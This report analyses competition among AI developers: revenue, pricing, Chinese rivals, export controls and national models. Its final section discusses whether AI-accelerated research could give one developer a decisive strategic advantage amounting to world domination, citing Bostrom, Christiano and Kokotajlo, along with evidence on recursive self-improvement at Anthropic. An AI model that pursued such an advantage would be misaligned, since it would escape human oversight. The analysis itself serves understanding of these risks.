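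Ramp's customers may not be typical. The median venture-backed start-up spent $76 per employee per month on AI, compared with $7 at companies owned by private equity firms, so Ramp's figures depend a lot on its mix of customers.

Anthropic also has some very large customers, two of which provided nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that about 250 customers each brought in at least $10 million in the year to September 2026. But the number bringing in at least $100,000 had grown from about 950 to more than 11,900 in a year, so losing any one of these customers would now matter less.

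### Falling prices and customers who can leave

The OECD estimates that quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80%, which amounts to halving every year. Prices for programming and for AI agents also fell sharply, so customers with demanding work benefited too.

Price cuts continued in late July 2026, when OpenAI lowered the prices of two models below its flagship by up to 80%, three days after Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3. Lower prices and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. That was only about 3.5% of its third-quarter revenue, and growth in usage more than made up for it.

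Growth in usage may not always make up for lower prices. Ramp recorded almost no growth in spending on tokens in August and September, although the number of tokens kept rising. Its economist, Ara Kharazian, attributes this to falling prices at the frontier and more efficient models. The figures cover only two months and Ramp's own customers, but they are consistent with the slowdown in Anthropic's quarterly growth from 144% to 47%.

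Customers are largely free to switch developers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's long commitments to suppliers with its customers' ability to leave at any time. Kharazian similarly thinks large buyers have more bargaining power than developers. These buyers rarely promise to spend more than usual, and when they do, developers give them discounts. Cloud companies also make switching easier by selling several developers' models through one account.

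The OECD takes the rapid turnover among the models with the best performance for their price as a sign of competitive pressure, citing *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), a working paper by Demirer and others. This turnover gives customers a reason to switch models, but it is weak evidence that they do.

Anthropic's customers have mostly stayed so far. Its net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026, meaning that existing customers were spending nine times as much as a year earlier. They could still have moved some work elsewhere, for example by sending routine requests to a cheap open-weight model and keeping Claude for difficult programming. This would explain how open-weight models gained a larger share of tokens while Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold.

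### Bundling and personal agents

Customers may find it harder to leave an AI agent than a model. *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* (von Thun) describes agents that send emails, make reservations and buy things for their users. Such an agent learns its user's preferences and connects to the user's calendar, bank and social media accounts. Someone who switches to a rival has to teach the new agent those preferences and reconnect those accounts, even if the underlying models are equally good.

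Large technology companies can also bundle an agent with products people already use. Google does this with Search and Android, Meta with WhatsApp and Instagram, and Microsoft with Office. Suppose a customer thinks an independent agent is worth $30 a month and Microsoft's is worth $20. If Microsoft's comes with Office at no extra charge, the independent developer can charge at most $10. The OECD adds that fear of cyberattacks could push customers towards agents that come with security software, which would also favour large companies with many products.

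Bundling doesn't necessarily protect a model's developer. Microsoft relies heavily on other companies' models, as Pejic notes, and could change the one behind its agent without asking Office users to switch. Anthropic faces a similar risk when it sells through cloud companies. They bill the customer, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could favour their own models.

Independent developers are also trying to build closer ties with their customers. More than half of Anthropic's customers that spend at least $100,000 a year now use both its developer platform and one of its own applications, up from about 30% at the end of 2025. Customers that use both have more to replace if they leave Anthropic.

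Von Thun directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. His argument is about the future, and he offers no measurements of lock-in. He accepts that the market for agents is still competitive. His case would be stronger if people kept using an agent after a clearly better or cheaper one appeared, and weaker if they could move their preferences and connections to another agent.

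### Is it a race between two firms?

Several commentators say that only two firms are left in the race, but they name different pairs. In July 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis called OpenAI and Anthropic a duopoly and ranked Google fifth, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *OpenAI與Anthropic形成雙強格局 Google算力策略失誤跌落第五* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of its report. SemiAnalysis's main evidence was that the two were adding about the same annualised revenue each month. Programming and software engineering made up more than 70% of API revenue, and both companies had popular programming tools.

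In December, Pejic named Anthropic and Google instead. Anthropic had just raised $107 billion from its share offering and a private share sale. He argues that OpenAI would struggle to raise money from the public on good terms because it has larger losses and lower sales. Google can pay for new models with money from its other businesses.

Some of Pejic's case against OpenAI is weak. Published figures put OpenAI's latest quarterly operating loss at $10.9 billion and Anthropic's at $567 million, a ratio of about 19, not the 24 he gives. The ratio means little because Anthropic would have made an operating profit without a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' donations. Pejic also says that OpenAI put consumers ahead of businesses. That may explain how it fell behind, but *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that its president said in November that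 business sales now bring in most of its revenue. OpenAI's revenue is growing about as fast as Anthropic's.

Pejic and SemiAnalysis draw opposite conclusions from Google's ownership of chips. Pejic thinks that chips, data centres and well-known products will let Google spend ever more on its models. SemiAnalysis thinks that Google weakened its own research by agreeing to supply Anthropic with up to a million of its newest AI chips, with no right to take them back. Both could be right, since a chip shortage in 2026 might hold Google's models back for a year without damaging its finances.

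SemiAnalysis and Pejic disagree mostly because they measure different things. SemiAnalysis looks at current sales to businesses, where OpenAI and Anthropic lead, while Pejic looks at who can afford to keep building better models. One could also argue for OpenAI and Google based on consumers, since ChatGPT is the most popular chatbot and Google reaches people through search and smartphones. Each possible pair has some support, so it is more accurate to say that three firms lead than two. These three are also the only developers that have led Epoch AI's index since 2023. SemiAnalysis, however, thought Meta might overtake Google within six months.

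OpenAI's price cut in July may be evidence against a duopoly, because two firms that controlled the market should be able to keep prices high. The timing suggests that Moonshot's release of an open-weight model prompted the cut, in which case a company outside the supposed duopoly was limiting what OpenAI could charge. SemiAnalysis put gross margins on API sales at more than 85%, so each dollar of sales cost less than 15 cents to serve. If that held for the discounted models, OpenAI could cut their prices by 80% and still cover its running costs.

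However, the July cuts didn't apply to OpenAI's most capable model. Writing in *AI*, Parekh (2026) also calls the frontier a race between OpenAI and Anthropic, and reports that their best models have the same list price and about the same score on Epoch AI's index. A duopoly is more plausible for the hardest work, where cheaper models are poor substitutes, although close competition between the two firms could also explain the matching prices.

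## Is AI development spreading to more countries?

All three developers that have led Epoch AI's index are American, and the company whose release seems to have prompted OpenAI's July 2026 price cut is Chinese. Nearly every other developer near the frontier is from one of those two countries. China has gained many developers since 2023, but the rest of the world has gained very few that can compete with them.

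### More developers, but mostly in two countries

American and Chinese organisations released 147 of the 164 models in Akimitsu's sample for 2025. Organisations in all other countries released the remaining 17, or about 10%. That puts the country HHI between 4,040 and about 4,150, depending on how many countries those 17 came from.

Akimitsu's country index rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, so the effective number of countries fell from 3.4 to 1.8. The rise to over 4,000 by 2025 is fairly solid, because the sample has more than 100 models in each year from 2023 to 2025. The 2026 figure is based on only 23 models. If each model belongs to one country, sixteen must have come from one country, six from another and one from a third. If three of the sixteen had come from the second country instead, the index would have been about 4,750.

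China's lead in releases depends on which models are counted. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index puts the United States ahead of China by 50 models to 30. Stanford also puts the performance gap between the two countries' best models at only 2.7%.

The gap between American and Chinese models looks larger when measured in time than in scores, since a small difference in score can take months to make up. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated a lag of about eight months for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in April 2026.

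### How China came to have so many developers

Artificial Analysis' *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025) divides Chinese AI developers into large technology companies (such as Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance), start-ups, and companies from other industries (such as the food-delivery company Meituan). According to Global Neighbours' *Chinese AI Startups Make Gains in Challenge to U.S.-based OpenAI*, the start-up Zhipu (now Z.ai) grew out of Tsinghua University and released its first large language model in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT. Veterans of the AI company SenseTime founded another start-up, MiniMax.

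The number of Chinese models available rose from 14 to more than 500 in two years, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures in *Chinese AI models are popular. But can they make money?* The number of strong developers is much smaller. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in the same article that DeepSeek's success in 2025 led to a "culling" in which weaker developers retreated. A Bank of America analyst counts more than ten Chinese AI labs and expects fewer to survive.

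Publishing model weights helps Chinese AI developers find customers outside their crowded home market. Chinese companies spend about $50 billion a year on software, less than a tenth of what American companies spend, and revenue from Chinese consumers is negligible. A foreign programmer can download a free model and test it without signing a contract with an unfamiliar company.

Open models may also help Chinese industry. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that these models make it cheap to use AI in factories, logistics networks and robots, which strengthens China's manufacturing. If so, the Chinese government has a reason to support open release even when developers earn little from it.

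Open release has attracted users. Chinese models had about 66% of usage on OpenRouter in July 2026, compared with 33% for American ones, according to Akimitsu. Other estimates of the Chinese share are lower. Evli's *Do Chinese AI models threaten Anthropic* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that it rose from about 20% in June 2025 to 48% a year later, and Wing's *China's Open-Weight Takeover* gives 56% or 61%, depending on the method.

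OpenRouter's data leave out people who use ChatGPT, Gemini or ByteDance's Doubao directly, so none of these figures is a share of the world market. The Chinese share is good evidence that cost-conscious programmers like Chinese models, but it is little evidence of what the much larger number of chatbot users prefer.

### Popular models, small revenues

Six leading Chinese developers together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. The revenue figures below come from the research firm Rhodium Group, as reported in China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026). The overseas shares come from Huxiu's *从40亿到130亿美元，中国大模型这波增长，可能和你想得不一样* (2026), and the Z.ai share is an estimate.

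| Developer | Annualised revenue, 2026 | Share from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | $4 billion | not given |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion | not given |
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion | about 40% |
| Moonshot AI | $1 billion | more than half |
| MiniMax | $800 million | about 61% |
| DeepSeek | $500 million | not given |
| **All six** | **$10.5 billion** | |
| **OpenAI and Anthropic** | **$105 billion** | |

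The figure for DeepSeek may be too low. DonanımHaber's *Çinli yapay zekâlar kullanımda zirvedeler ama gelir üretmekte zorlanıyorlar* cites a September report that puts DeepSeek's expected annual revenue at $1 billion. Even so, revenue is more evenly spread in China than in the United States. The six companies' HHI is about 2,440, equivalent to about four equal-sized firms.

Open release is one reason these companies earn so little from popular models. In September 2026, eight companies offered Z.ai's GLM-5 on OpenRouter, some for less than Z.ai charged. In one 24-hour period, outside companies handled 75% of the model's tokens. Customers could also buy DeepSeek-V4-Pro from other suppliers for 87% less than DeepSeek charged.

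Chinese developers' revenue is growing quickly. Huxiu estimates that the main developers' annualised revenue rose from $4 billion in December 2025 to nearly $13 billion in August 2026. Z.ai roughly doubled its average price during the year, while its customers' token use rose more than 40-fold. Z.ai kept only 25% of its API revenue after running costs, however, compared with 83% for DeepSeek.

Investors have found it hard to judge which developers will last. Z.ai and MiniMax went public in January 2026. Z.ai's value peaked at over $127 billion, although its 2025 revenue was just $106 million (Fortune, 2026). Its shares fell 40% in two days when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Mint's *China AI Model Stocks’ $150 Billion Drop Shows No Sign of Easing* reports that the two companies have lost a combined $150 billion in value from their peaks, and both are still unprofitable. DeepSeek is preparing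 to go public too, which could draw investors away from them. China's large number of developers therefore depends partly on continued funding, and ByteDance and Alibaba could survive a funding shortage more easily than the start-ups.

### What do American export controls do?

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, which should weaken Chinese developers but would not necessarily reduce their number. The Commerce Department introduced the first broad controls in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. In December 2024 it extended them to high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment, as Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes.

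Chinese companies have little computing power. At the end of 2025 they had 5% of the world's total, or slightly more than a million H100-equivalents, which is less than Anthropic alone used. That figure excludes smuggled and rented chips, but it covers all uses of AI chips in China. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

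It is harder to show that the shortage has held back China's models. Epoch AI thinks the gap in computing power has probably not changed much over time, and neither has the gap in capability. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were reaching the domestic frontier. This does not prove that the controls failed, since without them Chinese developers might have overtaken American ones.

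The controls could matter more in the next few years. American companies are building data centres with millions of chips, while China is behind in making its own chips. Epoch AI considers it unlikely that the gap in capability will narrow much within two to three years. Tang Jie, whom Epoch AI describes as Zhipu's chief executive, has said that the gap may be widening.

Chinese chips could eventually make the export controls less effective. Meituan claims it trained LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, entirely on Chinese processors. According to Fortune, the model matched OpenAI's and Anthropic's releases from about five months earlier. If the claim is true, domestic chips are already good enough to train a model close to the frontier. But China also needs to make enough of them for experiments and serving customers. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings*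 finds that Chinese labs still rely on Nvidia while they explore domestic alternatives.

In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began reviewing applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal. The H200 is more capable than the chips that earlier rules allowed. The change could narrow the gap in computing power between the two countries, but only if the department grants enough licences and the Chinese government, which wants companies to buy domestic chips, lets them import the H200.

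In November the department restricted the renting of chips abroad. Until then, a Chinese developer that couldn't buy a chip could often rent the same model in a third country. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains how the new rule works:

1. A supplier must find out who will use the chips it sends to a data centre, including whether a customer has a Chinese parent company.
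2. It needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will give a company based in China more than a set amount of computing power. Linked data centres count as one.
3. A data centre that already serves such customers has 90 days to sort out its licences.

The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take about three months on 3,100 H100s, or just over a year on 750. A small developer could stay below the limit and still adapt or train modest models, but one that wants to train a frontier model abroad would have to exceed it. The rule is therefore more likely to weaken the strongest Chinese developers than to reduce the total number of developers.

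### Attempts in other countries

Of the developers outside the US and China, France's Mistral has come closest to the frontier. Its Mistral Large 2 was competitive in July 2024, but by June 2026 the company was more than a year behind the leader. Mistral said it trained Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, on 3,000 H200 chips. OpenAI was using the equivalent of more than 1.7 million H100s that month. Mistral also has less annual recurring revenue, at about $400 million, than any of the six Chinese developers in the table above.

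Publicly funded developers elsewhere have trained quite large models from scratch. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of data, so one can estimate the compute from published figures:

| Developer | Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | Falcon-180B (2023) | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ |
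| National Institute of Informatics, Japan | LLM-jp-3 172B (2024) | 172 billion | 2.1 trillion | $2.2 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Swiss universities and supercomputing centre | Apertus 70B (2025) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ |

Apertus used about two-thirds as much compute as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which came out seven months later. But in its developers' own tests of general language understanding, Apertus only roughly matched a Llama model Meta released in 2024. DeepSeek's advantage must come largely from better methods, data and post-training, which a government can't buy as easily as chips.

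Several governments have enough chips for a follower's final training run. In 2025, India gave the start-up Sarvam access to 4,096 H100s, which could train a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in just over two months. Europe's JUPITER supercomputer in Germany has about 24,000 chips of similar speed and could do it in under two weeks if its many scientific users gave up their time on it.

Experiments would be a larger problem, since they might cost twenty times as much as the $10 million final run. Each of the ten European teams that the German agency SPRIND supports can get up to €26.5 million, which would pay for the final run but not the experiments. The whole programme's money might be just enough for one developer to do both. Spreading it over ten teams gives more of them a chance but leaves each one too small to compete.

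The Gulf states have much more money, but a data centre in the Gulf doesn't necessarily serve a Gulf developer. OpenAI is a partner in Stargate UAE, the largest project in Abu Dhabi. Epoch AI estimates that the Saudi oil company Aramco used slightly more compute to train its largest model than DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro. However, Aramco has never been less than a year behind the leading developer.

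Downloads of open-weight models show a similar pattern. Longpre and colleagues attribute 17.1% of recent downloads to Chinese organisations and 15.8% to American ones, followed by Britain with 3.6%, India with 3.4% and France with 1.0%. More than half of the downloads went to individuals and online communities not tied to a particular country, so people in many places adapt models even though few countries produce the original models.

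### Does a country need its own model and chips?

Some national projects adapt foreign models. In September 2025 a university and a technology company in Abu Dhabi presented K2 Think, which they had built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Sarvam based an earlier Indian model on one of Mistral's.

South Korea takes a stricter view of what counts as a national model. In 2025 its government chose five teams to compete to build one. In January 2026 it dropped Naver, the country's largest internet company, because Naver's entry used a Qwen component to process images.

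Whether such a rule makes sense depends on which risk a country wants to guard against. A downloaded model is enough protection against a price rise or a foreign company cutting off service. If the concern is that Chinese companies will stop publishing their weights, training a model from scratch gives the country experienced staff who could keep developing models, although the model they train may be worse than the foreign one it replaces.

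The OECD warns that countries without their own developers could face higher prices, interruptions and suppliers that offer their best models only to selected customers. They could still gain from using AI, but most of the profit from developing it would go abroad.

Countries that use foreign chips also depend on the supplier country's export rules. The United States already required licences to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, and the November rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The restrictions can also apply to chips that a data centre already has. For example, a foreign data centre would need American authorisation if it later started renting more than the permitted amount of computing power to a Chinese company, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*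 (2026).

No country is independent by the strictest standard. American companies design most AI chips, but Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced chip manufacturing at 92%, and a Dutch company makes the machines used to manufacture those chips. This gives Taiwan and the Netherlands some influence over AI development without a frontier model of their own. Copying the whole supply chain would be very expensive for France or India, and they might gain more security from having several suppliers, a stock of chips and staff who can adapt whichever open model is best.

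### Two poles or many?

The number of countries that matter depends on what one measures, and above all on how capable a model has to be:

| Measure | Main countries | Country HHI | Effective number of countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that have led Epoch AI's index since 2023 | United States only | 10,000 | 1 |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and six Chinese developers, 2026 | United States 91%, China 9% | about 8,350 | 1.2 |
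| Models above $10^{25}$ FLOP, mid-2025 | United States 26 of 33, China 4 | about 6,400 | 1.6 |
| Developers within a year of the leader, June 2026 | United States 5, China 4 | about 5,060 | 2.0 |
| Akimitsu's sample of releases, 2025 | China 79 of 164, United States 68 | 4,040–4,150 | 2.4–2.5 |
| Recent open-weight downloads from a known country, to August 2025 | China 41%, United States 38% | about 3,270 | 3.1 |

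The revenue row leaves out Google and developers in other countries, and downloads include image and speech models, so the last column is only a rough guide.

American developers have held the lead without a break. The developers within a year of the leader are mostly from the United States and China, in about equal numbers. Development is spread across many countries only among models more than a year behind, where France, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, Switzerland and others have all trained large models of their own.

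A third centre of AI development would need a developer outside the United States and China that stays within a year of the leader for several generations of models. Mistral did so for one generation. Many governments could afford a follower's final training run, so the harder task is probably to keep a strong research team together and pay for its experiments year after year.

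## Could one developer still pull far ahead of the rest?

The number of AI developers would matter much less if one of them started improving its models far faster than the others. This could happen if AI speeds up AI research. The developer with the best models would have the best automated researchers, which would help it build even better models, and a lead of a few months could grow until nobody could catch up. By November 2026 there was fairly good evidence that AI had sped up research at one leading developer, Anthropic, but much less evidence that Anthropic was pulling ahead of its closest rivals.

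### When would a lead be decisive?

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages large enough for complete world domination. According to a blog summary of the relevant chapter, also titled *Superintelligence* (2020), he thought a lead of only months might be enough, because a project that built a machine far more intelligent than people in that time could stop every rival.

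For an AI developer to gain such an advantage in this way, four things would have to be true:

1. AI speeds up AI research, and better models speed it up more.
2. Most of the extra speed stays with the leader.
3. The speed-up lasts long enough to turn a small lead into a large one.
4. The leader can turn better models into power before rivals and governments respond.

Better technology may not give a small group that much power. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made this point in *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter. He argued that if a team with a billion-dollar budget became 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. Even a 10,000-fold increase would give it only a modest fraction of world output. He also thought a dominant company was more likely to have its assets seized by force than to seize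 other people's.

Developers are much larger now than the team in Christiano's example. Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 amounts to $68 billion a year, so it would need to grow about 150-fold, not 10,000-fold, to reach $10 trillion. Christiano also agreed that a very fast jump in capability could be decisive, especially if it surprised most of the world.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues that one project could gain a decisive advantage even if progress is gradual. Some people think this is ruled out because other projects would be only slightly behind and could form coalitions against the leader. But if AI made technology advance ten times as fast, a three-year lead would be worth 30 years of progress at the old pace. At a hundred times the old pace, a lead of less than four months would be worth as much.

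### How quickly could the gap grow?

The effect of a speed-up on followers depends on how much of it spreads to them. Measure progress in months at today's pace, and suppose followers start four months behind. The leader now moves at $m$ times today's pace, and a share $s$ of the extra speed reaches followers through hiring, published methods and distillation. After a year, the gap is

$$4 + 12(m - 1)(1 - s)$$

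If the leader moves twice as fast for a year and none of the extra speed spreads to followers, it makes 24 months of progress while they make 12, so the gap grows from 4 months to 16. If three-quarters of the extra speed spreads, followers make 21 months of progress and the gap grows to only 7 months.

| Share of extra speed that spreads | Followers' progress in a year | Gap after a year, at today's pace | Lag in calendar time |
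|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 16 months | 8 months |
| Half | 18 months | 10 months | 5 months |
| Three-quarters | 21 months | 7 months | 3.5 months |
| All | 24 months | 4 months | 2 months |

The last column shows how long ago the leader reached the followers' current level, which is how researchers usually measure catch-up lags. When three-quarters of the extra speed spreads to followers, this lag falls from 4 months to 3.5, even though the gap in capability almost doubles. Once the leader has accelerated, a steady or shrinking lag is weak evidence that followers are keeping up.

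The size of the speed-up matters as much as how far it spreads. If none of it spreads to other developers, the gap after a year is less than 8 months for a leader working at 1.3 times today's pace, but 28 months for a leader working at three times today's pace. The formula also holds the leader's speed constant. If the leader instead worked at twice today's pace in the first year and four times in the second, the gap would reach 52 months if none of the speed-up spread, and 16 months if three-quarters of it did.

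### Is AI already speeding up research?

Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026, according to the company's own index (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) notes that Claude did none of it entirely on its own. The index also doesn't measure how much faster the work went.

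Anthropic was more cautious about speed at first. In August, it said in its public risk report that the speed-up from AI was significant but less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a confidential version in which Anthropic was less sure. The central estimate there was just below double, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a higher figure plausible.

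Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling in the pace of AI progress as "dramatically accelerated progress" if AI is plausibly the cause. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks at the company examining whether this had happened. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. In a separate review of Anthropic's risk report (2026), METR found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

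METR used Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index to measure how much faster Anthropic's models are improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a main estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

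Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In informal polls and interviews, users of its most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This was twice the gain staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. People are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, so METR's estimate from test scores is better evidence.

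But outsiders can't check that estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said a full account risked giving others a roadmap. If he is right, followers could use some of these methods but don't yet have them, which would make $s$ well below 1 for now.

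### Will the speed-up sustain itself?

Acceleration is self-sustaining if AI can keep speeding up its own progress without any growth in staff or computing power. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express the condition as a product of three numbers:

$$r \times e \times c > 1$$

Here $r$ is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so $r$ is about 1. $c$ is how many points a model gains on Epoch AI's index when efficiency rises about 2.7-fold, which is roughly 6.5. $e$ is the proportional increase in research effort from each additional index point. Therefore, $e$ must be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

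Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual increase is about 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from Claude after its models had improved by 16 points, which works out to about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, which would put the true increase even further below the threshold. But they also think the increase per point has been growing.

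The later reports from Anthropic's staff could change this result. An increase of 15% per point compounds to a doubling over five points. If the internal model that doubled staff's reported gain scored no more than five points above Mythos 5, the reports would imply that the threshold had been reached. That would be weak evidence. Research also needs chips, so doubling staff's productivity less than doubles total research effort.

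The shortage of chips for experiments also means that doubling the pace of AI progress takes far more than double the research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains this by supposing that better methods and more training compute normally contribute equally to progress. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding better methods, tripling the rate of improvement without more experiments takes nine times as much labour.

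Cotra estimates that labour would need to increase about tenfold, because faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner. This is close to the 12-fold gain that staff reported, but both figures are very rough. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. Anthropic said in a prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra also warns that a naive extrapolation of compounding progress leads to superintelligence within a year.

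A burst of fast progress could also end once AI has improved the parts of training that it is good at improving. For example, suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper would reduce the total cost by 45%, and even making it free would reduce the total by only half. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary gains "growth spurts".

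Human review of code had become the slowest step at Anthropic by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In the autumn, METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks large enough to stop further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the details of METR's bottleneck analysis, among other material, as the blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

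A developer can pull ahead without self-sustaining acceleration. In the gap formula, one year at twice today's pace adds 12 months to the lead if none of the leader's progress spreads to other developers. A leader can also use its revenue to pay for more staff and chips. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this feedback loop already operates inside individual companies, where better models bring in more money for computing power.

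### Models the public cannot use

Comparisons of public models may understate the leaders' lead, because developers use some models internally for months before releasing them. Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October 2026. All three were better than any public model, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* The first was already more than three months old when METR published its assessment on 5 November.

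Suppose a leader finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a follower releases an equally good one in August. The public lag is four months, but the actual lag may be up to seven, depending on how long the follower held back its own model. Developers that publish their weights soon after training have little unreleased progress.

Estimates of how fast a developer is progressing also depend on whether they include its unreleased models. According to thezvi, someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could claim that its pace hasn't changed, apart from a jump in capability with Mythos. The acceleration becomes clear only when the internal models are included.

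Other leaders have unreleased models too. The nonprofit METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). In early 2026 it judged that the best public models had about a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR put the figure for internal models at 16 hours or more. But the range for public models was 5 to 61 hours, so the difference is only slight evidence of a hidden lead.

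Some models are available only to selected customers. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos this way, and OpenAI restricted the full cybersecurity functions of GPT-6 Astra. In November 2026 OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox during testing. A follower that matches the public version of such a model may still be far behind on the tasks that version blocks.

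Withholding a model also makes distillation harder, because followers can't get its answers to train on. If distillation cuts a follower's lag from ten months to four, losing access to the newest models would push the lag back towards ten. The follower could still learn from older public models, and some approved customers might leak outputs, but a few vetted accounts are much easier to monitor than millions of ordinary ones.

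A developer earns no revenue from a model it doesn't release, and Anthropic and OpenAI have large bills for computing power. A close rival may also release a similar model first. These pressures make it hard to withhold a commercially valuable model for years, although selling it to a few large customers would bring in some revenue.

### What could keep developers close together?

Several leaders may automate their research at the same time. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, and it aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028. If Anthropic moved at twice today's pace and OpenAI at 1.8 times, OpenAI would fall only 2.4 months further behind each year. A developer whose pace hadn't changed would fall 12 months further behind Anthropic each year. Automation could therefore separate a small group of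 leaders from everyone else without putting any one of them far ahead of the others.

Public rankings still showed a close contest in 2026. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of each other in March on a leaderboard where people compare models' answers. A 22-point lead means people prefer the higher-ranked model about 53% of the time. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a widely used index. These results make a large hidden lead somewhat less likely, though they don't measure how useful each developer's internal models are for research.

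Past accelerations have also spread between developers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, and attributes it to reasoning models. These spread from OpenAI to DeepSeek within four months. Methods for automating research may spread more slowly, because a developer can use them without releasing anything that rivals could study.

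Researchers who change employers, as several at Thinking Machines and Google did, can still take such methods with them. But as AI does more of the research, rivals may gain less from hiring people, because they can't hire away an automated researcher.

Theft could close the gap much faster than hiring. Someone who stole the leader's weights would immediately have its latest model, including any progress it had kept secret. Rodriguez says Anthropic plans to make its models harder to steal by the time it reaches its acceleration threshold. A developer that stole the weights but lacked the chips to run thousands of automated researchers and test their ideas could catch up briefly and then fall behind again. Kokotajlo accepts that his argument for a decisive lead fails if AI makes leaks at least ten times as frequent.

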